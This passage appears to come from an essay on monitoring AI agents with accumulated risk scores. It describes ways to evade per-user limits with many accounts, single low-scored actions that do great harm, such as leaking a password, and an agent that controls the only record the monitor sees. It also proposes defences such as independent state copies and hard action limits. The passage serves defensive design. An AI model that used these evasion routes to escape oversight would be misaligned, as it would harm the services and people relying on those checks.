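An adversary can evade a limit on each user's total harm by spreading the harm over many unrelated accounts. The service can still add up harm by target, for example all changes to one database or all payments to one recipient, whoever makes them. Opening more accounts doesn't give the adversary more databases to damage. Totals by target work poorly when the harm is spread over many targets, as with fraudulent messages to thousands of people.

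The service could also trust new accounts less by starting their totals at 25 instead of zero. An adversary who used a new account for each of the 100 sessions of ten actions could then accumulate 3,500 points instead of 6,000. But by the same approximation as before, about 8% of honest new accounts would set off an alarm before their totals first fell to zero.

Tracking the total score for the whole service requires no identities, but it can reveal only large schemes. With 100,000 honest actions a day, the daily total averages 80,000 points and varies by about 630 through chance. An adversary that adds 1,000 points a day would stand out clearly after ten days if honest behaviour stayed the same, but a rise of just over 1% in the average honest score would look identical.

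### When one small action does great harm

A monitor's memory of earlier actions can't help when a single action does all the damage. For example, an agent might send out a password that gives a stranger control of a company's systems, in a message that the monitor scores at 2 points. A random audit would come too late. The calculated limit applies to risk points, so it limits real harm only as far as the monitor scores harm correctly.

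The error can be unlimited if the adversary controls the data used to compute the score. Urbina and colleagues note that an attacker who controls all sensors and actuators can drive the plant into any state while making every reading match the predicted value. An AI agent is in a similar position if it writes the only record of its own actions that the monitor sees.

Automatic correction can limit lasting damage. In the power grid simulations, attackers sent false commands to equipment, and a controller that responded to accumulated errors eventually returned the grid to its normal frequency. The temporary disturbance could still damage generators. The same kind of controller didn't prevent lasting harm from false sensor readings. In Umsonst and Sandberg's calculations, it nearly doubled the harm such an attacker could do undetected, although in practice it also made the attack easier to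 detect. An AI service could compare permissions and account balances with an independent copy every night and undo unexplained changes, but the agent must not be able to alter that copy.

To limit irreversible harm, the service has to restrict what a single action can do. It can withhold passwords the agent doesn't need, cap the size of payments, or require a person to approve every deletion of a live database. These restrictions don't depend on the action's score, so knowing the threshold doesn't help an adversary get around them.
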